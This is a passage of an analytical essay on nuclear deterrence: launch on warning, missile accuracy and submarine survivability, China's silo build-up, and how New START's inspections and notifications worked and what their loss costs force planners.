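Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about how frightened Moscow was. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence officials judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and were talking about it for political effect. But the 1990 review, which the government released in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles later used the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was far from operational in November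 1983 and that the Pact's observers had watched the exercise calmly.

Miles has the better evidence about the exercise itself. There is less archival evidence of what Andropov, by then the Soviet leader and gravely ill, privately thought, and either fear or routine caution would have produced a partial alert. In either case, the Soviets had spent two years building a system to detect an attack that Washington was not planning.

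### Launching before the warheads land

A government that fears losing its missiles in their silos can plan to fire them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight, so that even accurate warheads hit empty silos. Strategists call this launch on warning or launch under attack. The plan helps even if it might fail. In the attack that destroys 72 percent of 1,000 silos, an even chance that the defender launches in time raises the average number of missiles that escape destruction from 280 to 640.

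Launching on warning leaves the president very little time to decide. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach Washington. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline in which satellites detect the heat of the missile's engines after one minute, officers report their confidence in the warning at four minutes, and radars detect the warheads at about ten. The president then has roughly seven minutes to deliberate. Under current American doctrine, the president can launch the silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack.

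A second sensor can rule out most false alarms and still leave a president unsure whether an attack is real. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and that satellites produce one convincing false alarm every ten years. An alarm is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. If radars rule out 99 percent of the false alarms and wrongly confirm the rest, a confirmed alarm is still about as likely to be false as real. A president who launched on one would have about an even chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

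False alarms have happened on both sides. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

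New weapons could shorten the timeline further. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it has circled the earth. Wright and Fetter calculate that such a warhead could reach Washington from Russia in under 20 minutes, and that radars might not confirm the attack until five minutes before the explosion. If the attacker disguised the weapons as satellites, there could be only a few minutes of warning, and as few as five warheads might be enough to kill the leaders who would order retaliation. Wright and Fetter think a government would risk such an attack only if it already believed war was coming. They worry more that countries will respond by making decisions faster in a crisis.

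### Better aim and better sensors

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that computers have weakened the two traditional ways of protecting missiles, hardening and hiding them. According to their 2017 summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Leaving reliability aside, this means the ratio of the warhead's lethal radius to its typical miss distance rose about fivefold.

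Press calculates in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the chance of two Minuteman warheads destroying a Russian silo rose from 79 to about 96 percent as the typical miss shrank from 183 meters to about 120. Halving the miss distance lets a warhead with one eighth of the explosive power be just as effective against a silo. Press adds that better aim reduces fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys another warhead, so an attacker can send three warheads at a silo instead of two and explode them high enough to produce little fallout.

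None of this helps an attacker whose missiles all share a guidance flaw, or whose warheads arrive at empty silos. But it removes much of the reassurance people had in 1983, when even an attack that went well would have left more than a quarter of the silos intact.

Hidden forces face a different threat, from better surveillance. Press describes drones that can watch from outside enemy airspace, radar satellites that track moving vehicles, and AI that picks out launchers and submarines from masses of sensor data. Even during the Cold War, Lieber and Press note, the United States for periods trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They also conclude that arms control has a drawback, because cutting nuclear weapons leaves an attacker with fewer targets while its conventional weapons and sensors keep improving.

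### Why a disarming strike still looks out of reach

Finding a mobile launcher once is much easier than destroying it. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometers an hour, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where it was seen. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, covering that circle takes about 45 warheads. If the missile arrives in 10 minutes, it takes about 5. Fewer are needed if the launcher has to stay on a few roads.

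Gaps in coverage add to the delay. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that 21 commercial SkySat satellites together photograph a given place about six times a day, and that up to 30 times a day is planned. Even 30 evenly spaced visits would leave gaps of 48 minutes. A launcher that set off just after one visit could travel for 78 minutes before a missile fired at the time of the next visit arrived. On the same assumptions, the attacker would need about 300 warheads to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. An attacker therefore needs to track the launcher continuously, with many kinds of sensor.

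In *Optimal Deterrence*, a 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton says that Lieber and Press assume a careless opponent. Launchers can hide under bridges, in tunnels or under camouflage and move when there is no surveillance overhead, which quickly makes old sightings useless. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) makes the same criticism of the wider scholarship. *Restrain and Hedge* (Bowen 2026) points out that China also has decoy launchers, covers that hide launchers from radar, and weapons that could degrade American satellites. Lieber and Press concede that their results for North Korea do not carry over directly to China or Russia, which are larger and better defended, so the two sides disagree less about those countries than they seem to.

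Concealment still does not guarantee that launchers would survive. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a planned American radar system could track China's launchers continuously, but thought their survival was uncertain because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with thousands of warheads can strike places where launchers might be without knowing that they are there. The obvious defense is to build more launchers, which is why FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) expected better tracking to feed arms races.

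Submarines are the strongest reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles with about 90 warheads in total, so an attacker has to find every submarine at sea. If ten are on patrol and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, it finds all ten only 35 percent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a sensor good enough to find one submarine may find them all. A weakness shared by many submarines would therefore help the attacker, unlike errors shared by many attacking weapons in a strike on silos, which protect the defender.

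No public evidence suggests that anyone has such a sensor. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American forces, which include hundreds of silos, bombers that can disperse and submarines that patrol undetected. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, even though some Russian forces have deteriorated.

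Planners have to look decades ahead. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up research, a rival might discover ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner could modify them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* dates the danger to the mid-2030s. Both are forecasts about discoveries nobody has made, and Fetter and Sankaran expect new technology to help forces stay hidden too, through better deception and communications. But the safety of submarines today does not rule out a threat to them in 2060. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, observe that Chinese AI surveillance could worry American planners even if it only appeared to threaten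 submarines.

### Missile defense and China's silos

Kent and Thaler worry that even a weak missile defense may stop the warheads that survive a first strike. This gives a country facing such a defense a reason to build more warheads. Suppose a country has 200 long-range warheads and its rival has 40 interceptors, firing four at each incoming warhead. The interceptors can stop 10 warheads, a small share of 200. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the force, 20 warheads are left, and the defense can stop half of them. If the country had 600 warheads, 60 would survive the same strike and 50 would get through.

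Bowen suggests that American efforts to limit damage in a nuclear war may have spurred both China's expansion and Russia's new weapons, several of which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as answers to missile defense. China's roughly 350 new silos are consistent with this explanation. American planners normally assign two warheads to each silo, so targeting the new silos could use about 700 of the roughly 1,600 warheads that the United States deploys. The Pentagon also assesses that China is close to being able to launch under attack.

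Press argues instead that China accepted a vulnerable arsenal for decades and moved toward assured destruction because it grew more powerful and more active abroad. In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, a 2026 Atlantic Council report, Kroenig and Rosenstein argue that China's purpose is offensive and that it wants to coerce the United States and displace it at the center of the international system.

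Observers cannot infer China's motive from the silos alone, since a country would build them whether it wanted a safer deterrent or freedom to attack Taiwan. A purely defensive motive does not easily explain the timing, because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, but China still had only about 200 warheads in 2019. China may have wanted more weapons because it had long feared American forces, and built them when it did because it had grown richer and more ambitious.

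Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, denies that missile defenses cause arms races, and notes that none followed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. That is largely true of the number of Russian warheads, but not of the kinds of weapon Russia developed. Peters makes a more serious argument for a modest defense, which is that it discourages small attacks. A rival that could otherwise make a threat with a handful of missiles would have to fire dozens or hundreds and risk an all-out reply. Peters also argues that the United States never struck first when it had clear superiority. This argument is weaker, because the Soviets' fears in the early 1980s did not depend on Washington intending to attack.

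Wright and Fetter estimate that a missile sending warheads through orbit to evade a defense can deliver only a third to a half of the warhead payload it could on an ordinary path. If it could deliver only a third as many warheads by orbit, and all of them got through, orbital weapons would be worth having only against a defense that stopped more than two thirds of ordinary warheads.

### Two answers for American policy

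Current American strategy includes counterforce strikes to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war. Kroenig and Rosenstein want to keep this strategy and load stored warheads onto existing missiles, so that the United States can deter China and Russia at once. They argue that authoritarian leaders value their regimes and weapons more than their people, and that threatening those weapons makes any use of nuclear weapons riskier for these leaders. Peters would add missile defenses, because two rivals acting together might be able to carry out a first strike that neither could alone.

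Acton proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems, and leaders, and target only conventional forces and the industry that supports them. In Acton's view, striking an enemy's nuclear forces cannot save enough lives to matter, because mobile missiles would survive and silos might be empty. Targeting those forces also frightens rivals into dispersing their weapons, delegating authority to fire them, or using them early. Acton suggests that in a crisis the United States might also refrain from trailing Chinese and Russian missile submarines.

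Part of this dispute is about morality. In *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence* (2023), Payne, Harvey and colleagues defend counterforce as the alternative to threatening cities. Acton does not propose to target cities either, but accepts that an all-out attack on military and industrial targets would destroy a country as a functioning state. A large counterforce attack would do much the same, because many of its targets are in or near cities.

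The two policies differ more clearly in how many weapons they require. Suppose that China and Russia each have 400 silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo takes 1,600 American warheads. If each rival insists on matching that total with one warhead per silo, each builds 1,600 silos, and the United States then needs 6,400 warheads. With one warhead per silo, all three countries can never meet their requirements at once. The race stops only if the rivals put at least four warheads on each missile, so that 400 silos can hold 1,600 warheads, but such missiles are also the most tempting targets for a first strike. Under Acton's policy, the United States does not add a target when China builds a new silo.

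The weak point of Acton's proposal is that a rival cannot see a target list, and American crews could quickly re-aim their missiles at silos. A Chinese officer planning for the worst would still assume that they might. Acton replies that if the United States visibly declined to match China's build-up, this would slowly become evidence that its targets had changed. I agree that it would be some evidence, but the existing American arsenal could still threaten a large part of China's force.

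Supporters of counterforce have to explain how the United States would win the arms race. It could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly soon, mostly from storage, but Acton doesn't expect further large increases until the early 2040s. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that nuclear modernization through 2034 will cost $946 billion, for a force of about the present size. Bowen would hold back for now, play down damage limitation and spend on factories in case China and Russia keep building. Acton and the advocates of a larger force both want modernization to continue, so their immediate disagreement over offensive weapons is mainly about whether to load the stored warheads and what to aim them at.

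## How nuclear verification works and what it tells a planner

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers. For nine of those years, each country's inspectors could visit the other's missile bases at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads, which satellite photographs of closed silos cannot show.

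Inspectors gained this access gradually. The SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and each side sent inspectors to the other's territory to confirm it. START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range forces that both sides were keeping. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the most it had carried in tests. Inspectors also waited at the gate of the Russian factory that assembled mobile missiles, and checked any vehicle large enough to hold one. One American recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. New START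 ended the monitoring at the factory gate and replaced the assumed numbers with counts of the warheads actually on each missile.

### How New START counted warheads

The system began with each government declaring, twice a year, how many warheads it had on land-based missiles, on submarine missiles, and at each base. A shared database listed the type and location of every missile, launcher and bomber the treaty covered.

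Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. START had required identifiers only for mobile missiles. Inspectors could read the numbers at a base and compare them with the database. If a country secretly built an extra missile, an inspector who came across it would find no matching entry, which would prove a violation, so the country would have to keep the missile away from every site inspectors might visit.

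Notifications kept the database up to date. Each side told the other when it moved a missile between sites or took one out of service, and gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) notes that this notice made it easier to track the missile by satellite. Alexander Yermakov, a researcher at Moscow's Primakov Institute, puts the average at five or six notifications a day.

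At exhibitions, each side showed the other new or converted weapons up close. By 2012, according to the State Department, Russia had displayed its RS-24 mobile missile. The United States had displayed the B-2A bomber, a missile submarine converted to other uses, and the B-1B bomber, which no longer carried nuclear weapons. The converted B-1Bs had a visible distinguishing feature so that Russia could recognize them later.

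The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage sites that held no deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts had to list how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose one to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided the number was still obvious. *Nukes Without Limits* (Dumbacher, 2026) reports that negotiators even specified the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

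The order of these steps made cheating harder. Hosts with extra warheads on some missiles could list them, but then the base's total would probably not match what their government had declared. Or they could leave the extra warheads off the list and hope the inspectors chose a different missile.

Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by jamming its satellites. A joint commission, which normally met twice a year, dealt with disputes and gaps in the text. Some American critics worried, for instance, that the treaty might not cover missiles on trains, because it defined a mobile launcher as "self-propelled" and a railway car is not. The Congressional Research Service thought the treaty's broader definition of a launcher would cover these missiles, and that the commission could work out how to inspect them.

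The United States and Russia had carried out 252 New START inspections by February 2018, the Arms Control Association reported. That is the maximum the treaty allows in seven years. At that pace, the total would have been about 325 when inspections stopped in March 2020. The two countries had exchanged 23,609 notifications by 7 April 2022, according to the association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. At the same daily rate, the total would have been about 25,500 when Russia stopped sending them in February 2023.

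### What a random inspection can catch

Ten inspections a year cannot cover a whole force, so they have to discourage cheating through the risk of exposure. Suppose a country breaks the rules at 5 of its 50 sites, and inspectors visit 10 sites at random. The first site has a 45 in 50 chance of being clean. If it is, the second has a 44 in 49 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 31 percent chance that the inspectors miss every violation, so they have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. If the country breaks the rules at only one site, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it.

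Counting warheads on individual missiles works the same way. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and inspectors check ten at random each year. If the country hides one extra warhead on each of 50 missiles, the inspectors have a 65 percent chance of catching it within a year and a 96 percent chance within three. If five extra warheads fit on one missile, the country would do better to hide all 50 on just 10 missiles. The chance of exposure would then fall to 18 percent within a year and 46 percent within three.

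These figures assume that the inspectors have no idea where to look. Better intelligence can improve their odds. If one of 50 sites were in violation and satellite photographs narrowed the search to 20, ten inspections would find it half the time. But the treaty gave inspectors no right to search outside the declared sites, so finding a missile hidden elsewhere depended on satellites and other intelligence.

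Whether a 20 percent risk of being caught is enough to deter a government from cheating depends on how much it would lose if caught. Suppose it gains 1 unit by cheating successfully and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. Its expected result from cheating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2, so it should comply. If it would lose only 2 units, the expected result is +0.4, and it should cheat. Inspections therefore work best against a government that wants to keep the treaty. One that no longer cares about the treaty can refuse to let the inspectors in.

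A planner can also use clean inspections to lower the estimated chance that a rival is cheating. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is cheating at 5 of its 50 sites. After ten clean inspections of randomly chosen sites, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If the planner instead suspects cheating at a single site, the same inspections lower the chance only to about 8 percent. Clean random inspections are therefore much better evidence against widespread cheating, which a force planner has more reason to fear, than against cheating at a single site.

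### When a violation matters

A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to affect the course of a war or whether a retaliatory force would survive. By this standard, a verification system can miss small violations and still be good enough if it detects significant ones in time for the other side to respond.

Fifty warheads above New START's limit would have been a clear violation, but they would have increased Russia's deployed force by only about 3 percent. Russia already had enough warheads to aim two at every American missile silo, and the extra ones would not have helped it find submarines at sea. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. They called this a serious compliance concern but did not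 judge that it threatened national security.

People who want stricter enforcement can reply that small violations are evidence about intentions and that tolerating them may invite larger ones. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser whom Dumbacher interviewed, values formal agreements partly because they make clear to both sides that cheating matters. These are good reasons to protest a few extra warheads, but not to buy more weapons in response.

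Small violations become more dangerous as forces shrink. The table uses Schelling's figures for cutting a force to 100 missiles when each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. It also includes an invented figure, a 1 percent chance that inspectors find any particular hidden missile.

| Limit on each side | Missiles needed for a successful first strike | Missiles the cheater must hide | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
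|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a handful | about 5% |
| 400 | just over 800 | about 400 | 98% |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | about 1,600 | almost 100% |

Under the lowest limit, a cheater needs very few hidden missiles, and inspectors are unlikely to find any of them. Schelling estimated that dominance requires a lead of two or three to one when forces are small, and perhaps ten to one when they are larger.

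This is as much a reason to protect small forces as to keep large ones. If each attacking missile had a one-in-ten chance of destroying its target, a cheater would need about 1,300 missiles against a force of 200, and would have to hide about 1,100 of them. Two countries that want deep cuts can make verification easier by first moving their weapons to places where they are harder to destroy, such as submarines.

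### What a planner learned, and what stayed unknown

Through New START, American planners learned how many warheads Russia had deployed, how it divided them among bases and missiles, and how it ran the force from day to day. Notifications showed, for example, when a submarine had unloaded its missiles before a long overhaul. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher that inspections had helped intelligence agencies understand how Russia organized its forces, and that Russia had learned the same about American forces.

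This knowledge built up over time. In the 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviets might hide spare mobile missiles and quickly add them to the force. After 15 years of counting missiles in and out under START, they were confident enough to accept looser rules on mobile missiles in New START. It also helped that Russia was by then adding fewer than ten missiles a year, while the Soviet Union had built dozens a year.

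The largest gap was in stored warheads, which the treaty stopped tracking once they came off a missile. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, even though some can carry 16 or more. A planner could know that a rival had about 1,550 accountable warheads and still have to worry about breakout, a rapid move beyond the limits before the other side could respond.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that each country could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. The American figure is lower than the theoretical 800 because only about half of the Minuteman missiles can take three warheads. The United States could realistically add another 400 to 500 on submarines, and Russia 200 to 300. Both could also put hundreds of weapons on bombers. If each side loaded everything it could, its arsenal could nearly double.

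How quickly they could do this matters as much as the totals. The United States could load its bombers in days or weeks, but submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months, and land-based missiles would take longer still. The treaty's limit of 800 launchers made a sudden expansion harder, because a country with spare missiles would have had few empty launchers for them. A planner therefore had some protection against breakout, mostly against the slower kinds.

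New START did not cover short-range nuclear weapons either. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that three American administrations tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on Russia's short-range weapons. The treaty also excluded some of Russia's newer long-range weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, but it did cover a new heavy missile and a hypersonic glider.

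Planners learned even less about the future. They could not tell from a notification 48 hours before a missile left the factory what the factory would be building in five years, and the treaty let both sides modernize as they liked within the limits. They also could not infer Russian leaders' intentions. Russia kept sending routine notifications after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the numbers it reported that year were within all three limits.

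### How the system ended

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but continued to exchange data and notifications. In August 2022 the United States told Russia that it wanted to resume inspections, and Russia refused. Russian officials said that Western limits on flights and visas kept their inspectors from reaching the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, called this explanation disingenuous, because governments can make exceptions for inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia then called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission, and in January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russian compliance.

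Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. Yermakov says Russia finally did so because it had to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was attacking their bases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. This is a stronger objection than the one about visas, since a bomber's location is useful to anyone who wants to destroy it. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February, and the United States soon withheld its own. Both governments said they would stay within the limits.

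In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used in 2021.

### What each side can still see alone

Satellites can still photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposed agreement in which countries would use national or commercial satellites to count one another's launchers and bombers without sending inspectors. This would help planners, but a launcher count leaves a wide range of possible warhead totals. If satellites show 500 missiles and analysts think they carry an average of 2.5 to 3.5 warheads each, the total could be anywhere from 1,250 to 1,750.

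National technical means can sometimes narrow this range. American officials used them, without inspections, to judge that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. But the State Department said that declarations and inspections had supplied information these sensors could not provide alone. It acknowledged that even a full return to inspections and data exchanges would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads in 2024.

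American officials could no longer check an exact declared number of Russian warheads, but they could still rule out a large violation. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a tiny error in an estimate could change the verdict on compliance. For three years in a row, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. The department said with high confidence, however, that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. In January 2026 it still estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded them, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

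The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. This is not evidence of a large violation, because the estimate includes weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted only one warhead per bomber.

New START's ban on interfering with satellites also ended with the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) describes experts' concern about this. Dumbacher points out that if an early-warning satellite's sensors suddenly stopped working, analysts might suspect an attack was under way.

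The United States and Russia still have agreements from 1988 and 1989 to notify each other of missile launches and major exercises. Schelling distinguished between inspections that catch the guilty and arrangements that help the innocent prove their innocence. Launch notifications help the innocent, since a country that announces a missile test in advance is less likely to alarm its rival. He also recommended keeping more inspectors and equipment than an agreement needed in normal times, so that they would be available in a crisis when both sides badly wanted to show they were not attacking. With New START gone, neither side has inspectors ready to go to the other's missile bases.

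Estimates will probably become less certain as the 2022 declarations age. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher that intelligence agencies would move from narrow estimates to a wider range of possibilities. He expected military commanders to respond by asking for more weapons, at a cost to the defense budget.

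## Whether verified information saves money

Five months before the Senate approved New START, General Kevin Chilton (2010) made much the same prediction that Elliott made after the treaty lapsed. Chilton headed U.S. Strategic Command, which plans and runs American long-range nuclear operations. He told senators that without the treaty's inspections and data, his planners would have to size American forces by "worst-case analyses". He said that hedging against a Russian surprise would become more complicated and more costly, and that the command would have to shift scarce intelligence resources toward Russia. He did not estimate the added cost.

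In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an “Arms Race 2.0”*, Rose Gottemoeller (2025), the treaty's chief American negotiator, claimed more broadly that predictability had let the Pentagon spend most of its money on conventional forces. Two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller (2026) warned that a country unsure of its rivals' forces may spend more on nuclear weapons than it needs to. Neither witness was neutral, since Gottemoeller had negotiated the treaty and Chilton's command had analyzed force levels for the negotiators. But Chilton was responsible for nuclear war plans and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much he relied on Russian cooperation.

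### What perfect information would be worth

The earlier example of the small, medium and large forces gives a way to put a number on the claim. S, M and L cost 5, 10 and 20 units, the chances of a low, middle and high threat are 80, 18 and 2 percent, and a country whose force is too small loses another 200. Suppose the planner could learn for certain which threat was coming before buying anything. The planner would buy S in 80 cases out of 100, M in 18 and L in 2, at an average cost of

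0.80 × 5 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 6.2 units.

An expected-utility planner, who would otherwise buy M and face an expected cost of 14, saves 7.8 units. A worst-case planner, who would otherwise buy L for 20, saves 13.8 units.

The worst-case planner's gain is entirely money saved, because L was already enough against every threat. The expected-utility planner's average spending falls by 3.8, from 10 to 6.2, and the other 4 units of its gain are the expected loss from a disaster it can now avoid. Information is therefore most likely to cut budgets in a government that actually plans against the worst case, as Chilton said his command would have to.

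### Why inspections are worth less, and sometimes more

Real inspectors sometimes miss threats. Suppose they can distinguish a low threat from a larger one, but not a middle threat from a high one, and they mistake one in ten larger threats for low ones. They will report a low threat 82 percent of the time, and about one in 41 of those reports will be wrong. An expected-utility planner buys S after a low report. After any other report, the chance of a high threat is one in ten, so the planner buys L. The average cost, including disasters the inspectors fail to prevent, is 11.7.

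| Planner | No inspections | Imperfect inspections | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 14 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Maxmin expected utility, high threat at 0 to 10 percent | 20 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Maximin | 20 | 20 | 6.2 |

These inspections save the expected-utility planner 2.3 units, less than a third of what perfect information would save. They save the maximin planner nothing, because even a favorable report leaves some chance of a high threat, and this planner ignores how small that chance is. The planner in the middle row saves the most, because that planner buys L when the odds are vague but not once the odds improve. Officials who insist, as McNamara did, that the worst case be plausible are closer to this planner than to the maximin planner.

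Inspectors also count today's weapons, while the planner is buying for the next decade. Even if inspectors are certain that the threat is low now, it could become high before the country has time to respond. Buying S is cheaper on average only if the chance of that is below 7.5 percent. If the chance is higher, the planner should buy L, however good the inspections are.

These calculations all treat the rival's force as fixed, which can understate the benefit. In the earlier illustration of a build-up, two governments that each overstated the other's force by half held 400 missiles apiece. If one government learned the truth and its rival stayed at 400, it would need only 300. If the rival cut its force in response, the first government could go down to 240, and it could reach 200 if the rival also learned the truth. Half of the first government's 200-missile reduction comes from its own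 information and half from its rival's cuts. A rival that builds for prestige, or to please its generals, would not make all of those cuts.

### What it would cost to go past the limits

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) comes close to estimating the cost of losing the treaty. It calculates what the Pentagon would pay to raise its deployed forces to the limits in three earlier agreements. The costs are in billions of 2020 dollars.

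| Deployed warheads | Method | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 to 2,200 | Existing plans | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | More warheads on each missile | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | More missiles, submarines and bombers | 114 to 172 | 3 to 8 |
| 6,000 | Mostly more warheads on each missile | 88 to 149 | 4 to 10 |
| 6,000 | Mostly more missiles, submarines and bombers | 410 to 439 | 24 to 28 |

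The first increase is free because the analysts counted weapons stored at bomber bases, and by that count the United States already had 1,962. They left out the Energy Department's cost of making extra warheads, which could be considerable for the larger forces.

The United States could thus roughly double its deployed force for either $100 million or more than $100 billion. The cheaper method puts more warheads on each missile, which makes each missile a better target. The expensive method, building more missiles and submarines, avoids this but takes decades, since any beyond those already planned would probably not arrive before the late 2030s.

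The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate how likely any of these choices was, so its figures alone are little help in estimating savings. If, for illustration, losing the treaty raised the chance of the choice in the third row by five percentage points, the expected one-time cost would rise by about $6 billion to $9 billion, spread over several decades.

The analysts also did not estimate the cost of replacing the lost monitoring, because they could not tell what the government would do. They noted that two recent missile-warning satellites had cost an average of $1.1 billion each. Inspections probably cost much less. If each one cost $5 million, a figure invented for illustration, the 18 a year that New START allowed would cost $90 million. American nuclear forces are expected to cost about $95 billion a year, so inspections at that price would pay for themselves if they cut the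 total by 0.1 percent.

Being inspected also costs money, since bases have to keep records and prepare for visitors. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* quotes a spokesperson for the Air Force's Global Strike Command as saying that the end of the treaty would let the command put more resources into its main mission.

### Savings from limits and savings from information

The budget office estimated the cost of ending the treaty's limits, and only part of that cost would come from losing information. Limits save money by keeping the rival from building, while information does so by showing that the rival has not built. In the example, a limit that reliably ruled out the high threat would let both planners buy M for 10, saving the expected-utility planner 4 units and the worst-case planner 10. Perfect information saves each planner 3.8 more, because it also shows when S is enough.

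The two kinds of saving are hard to separate in practice. A worst-case planner will not buy M on the basis of a promise, so an unverified limit saves that planner no money.

New START broke down in stages, which makes it a little easier to separate the value of its limits from the value of its inspections. For its last three years, the two governments had limits without shared information. Gottemoeller told senators that the United States could still confirm, using satellites and other sensors, that Russia had not begun a build-up, although it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. That is good evidence for the value of limits, but it weakens the case for inspections, because the United States kept part of the predictability without them.

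American deployments did not grow in those years either. The United States declared 1,377 warheads on missiles in September 2022. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* summarizes an estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues of about 1,370 in February 2026. But outside analysts have had less information since the declarations stopped, and the treaty's limit would have prevented a large increase regardless.

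Even the treaty limits may have changed less than their supporters suggest. Chilton acknowledged that Russia might have kept its missile force within them without a treaty. Soon after New START took effect, the Pentagon concluded that no plausible Russian expansion, even through cheating or breakout, would give Russia a militarily significant advantage, mainly because American submarines at sea would survive. If so, a more exact count of Russian warheads should make little difference to the size of the American retaliatory force. The count also matters little to counterforce planners, who can count silos by satellite and assign two warheads to each, regardless of how many warheads its missile carries.

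Governments size their forces for political effect as well as military need. The Congressional Budget Office thought that a large Russian lead in warheads might unnerve American allies or embolden Moscow, and that Washington might build more for that reason even if it saw no military need. Reliable warhead counts could prevent a build-up prompted by a false rumor of such a lead, but not if the lead were real.

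### Why spending rose anyway

Skeptics can point out that the projected cost of American nuclear forces more than doubled while New START's limits stayed the same. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office expected these forces to cost $400 billion over ten years. Its next estimates were $494 billion in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, $634 billion in 2021, $756 billion in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*, and $946 billion in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

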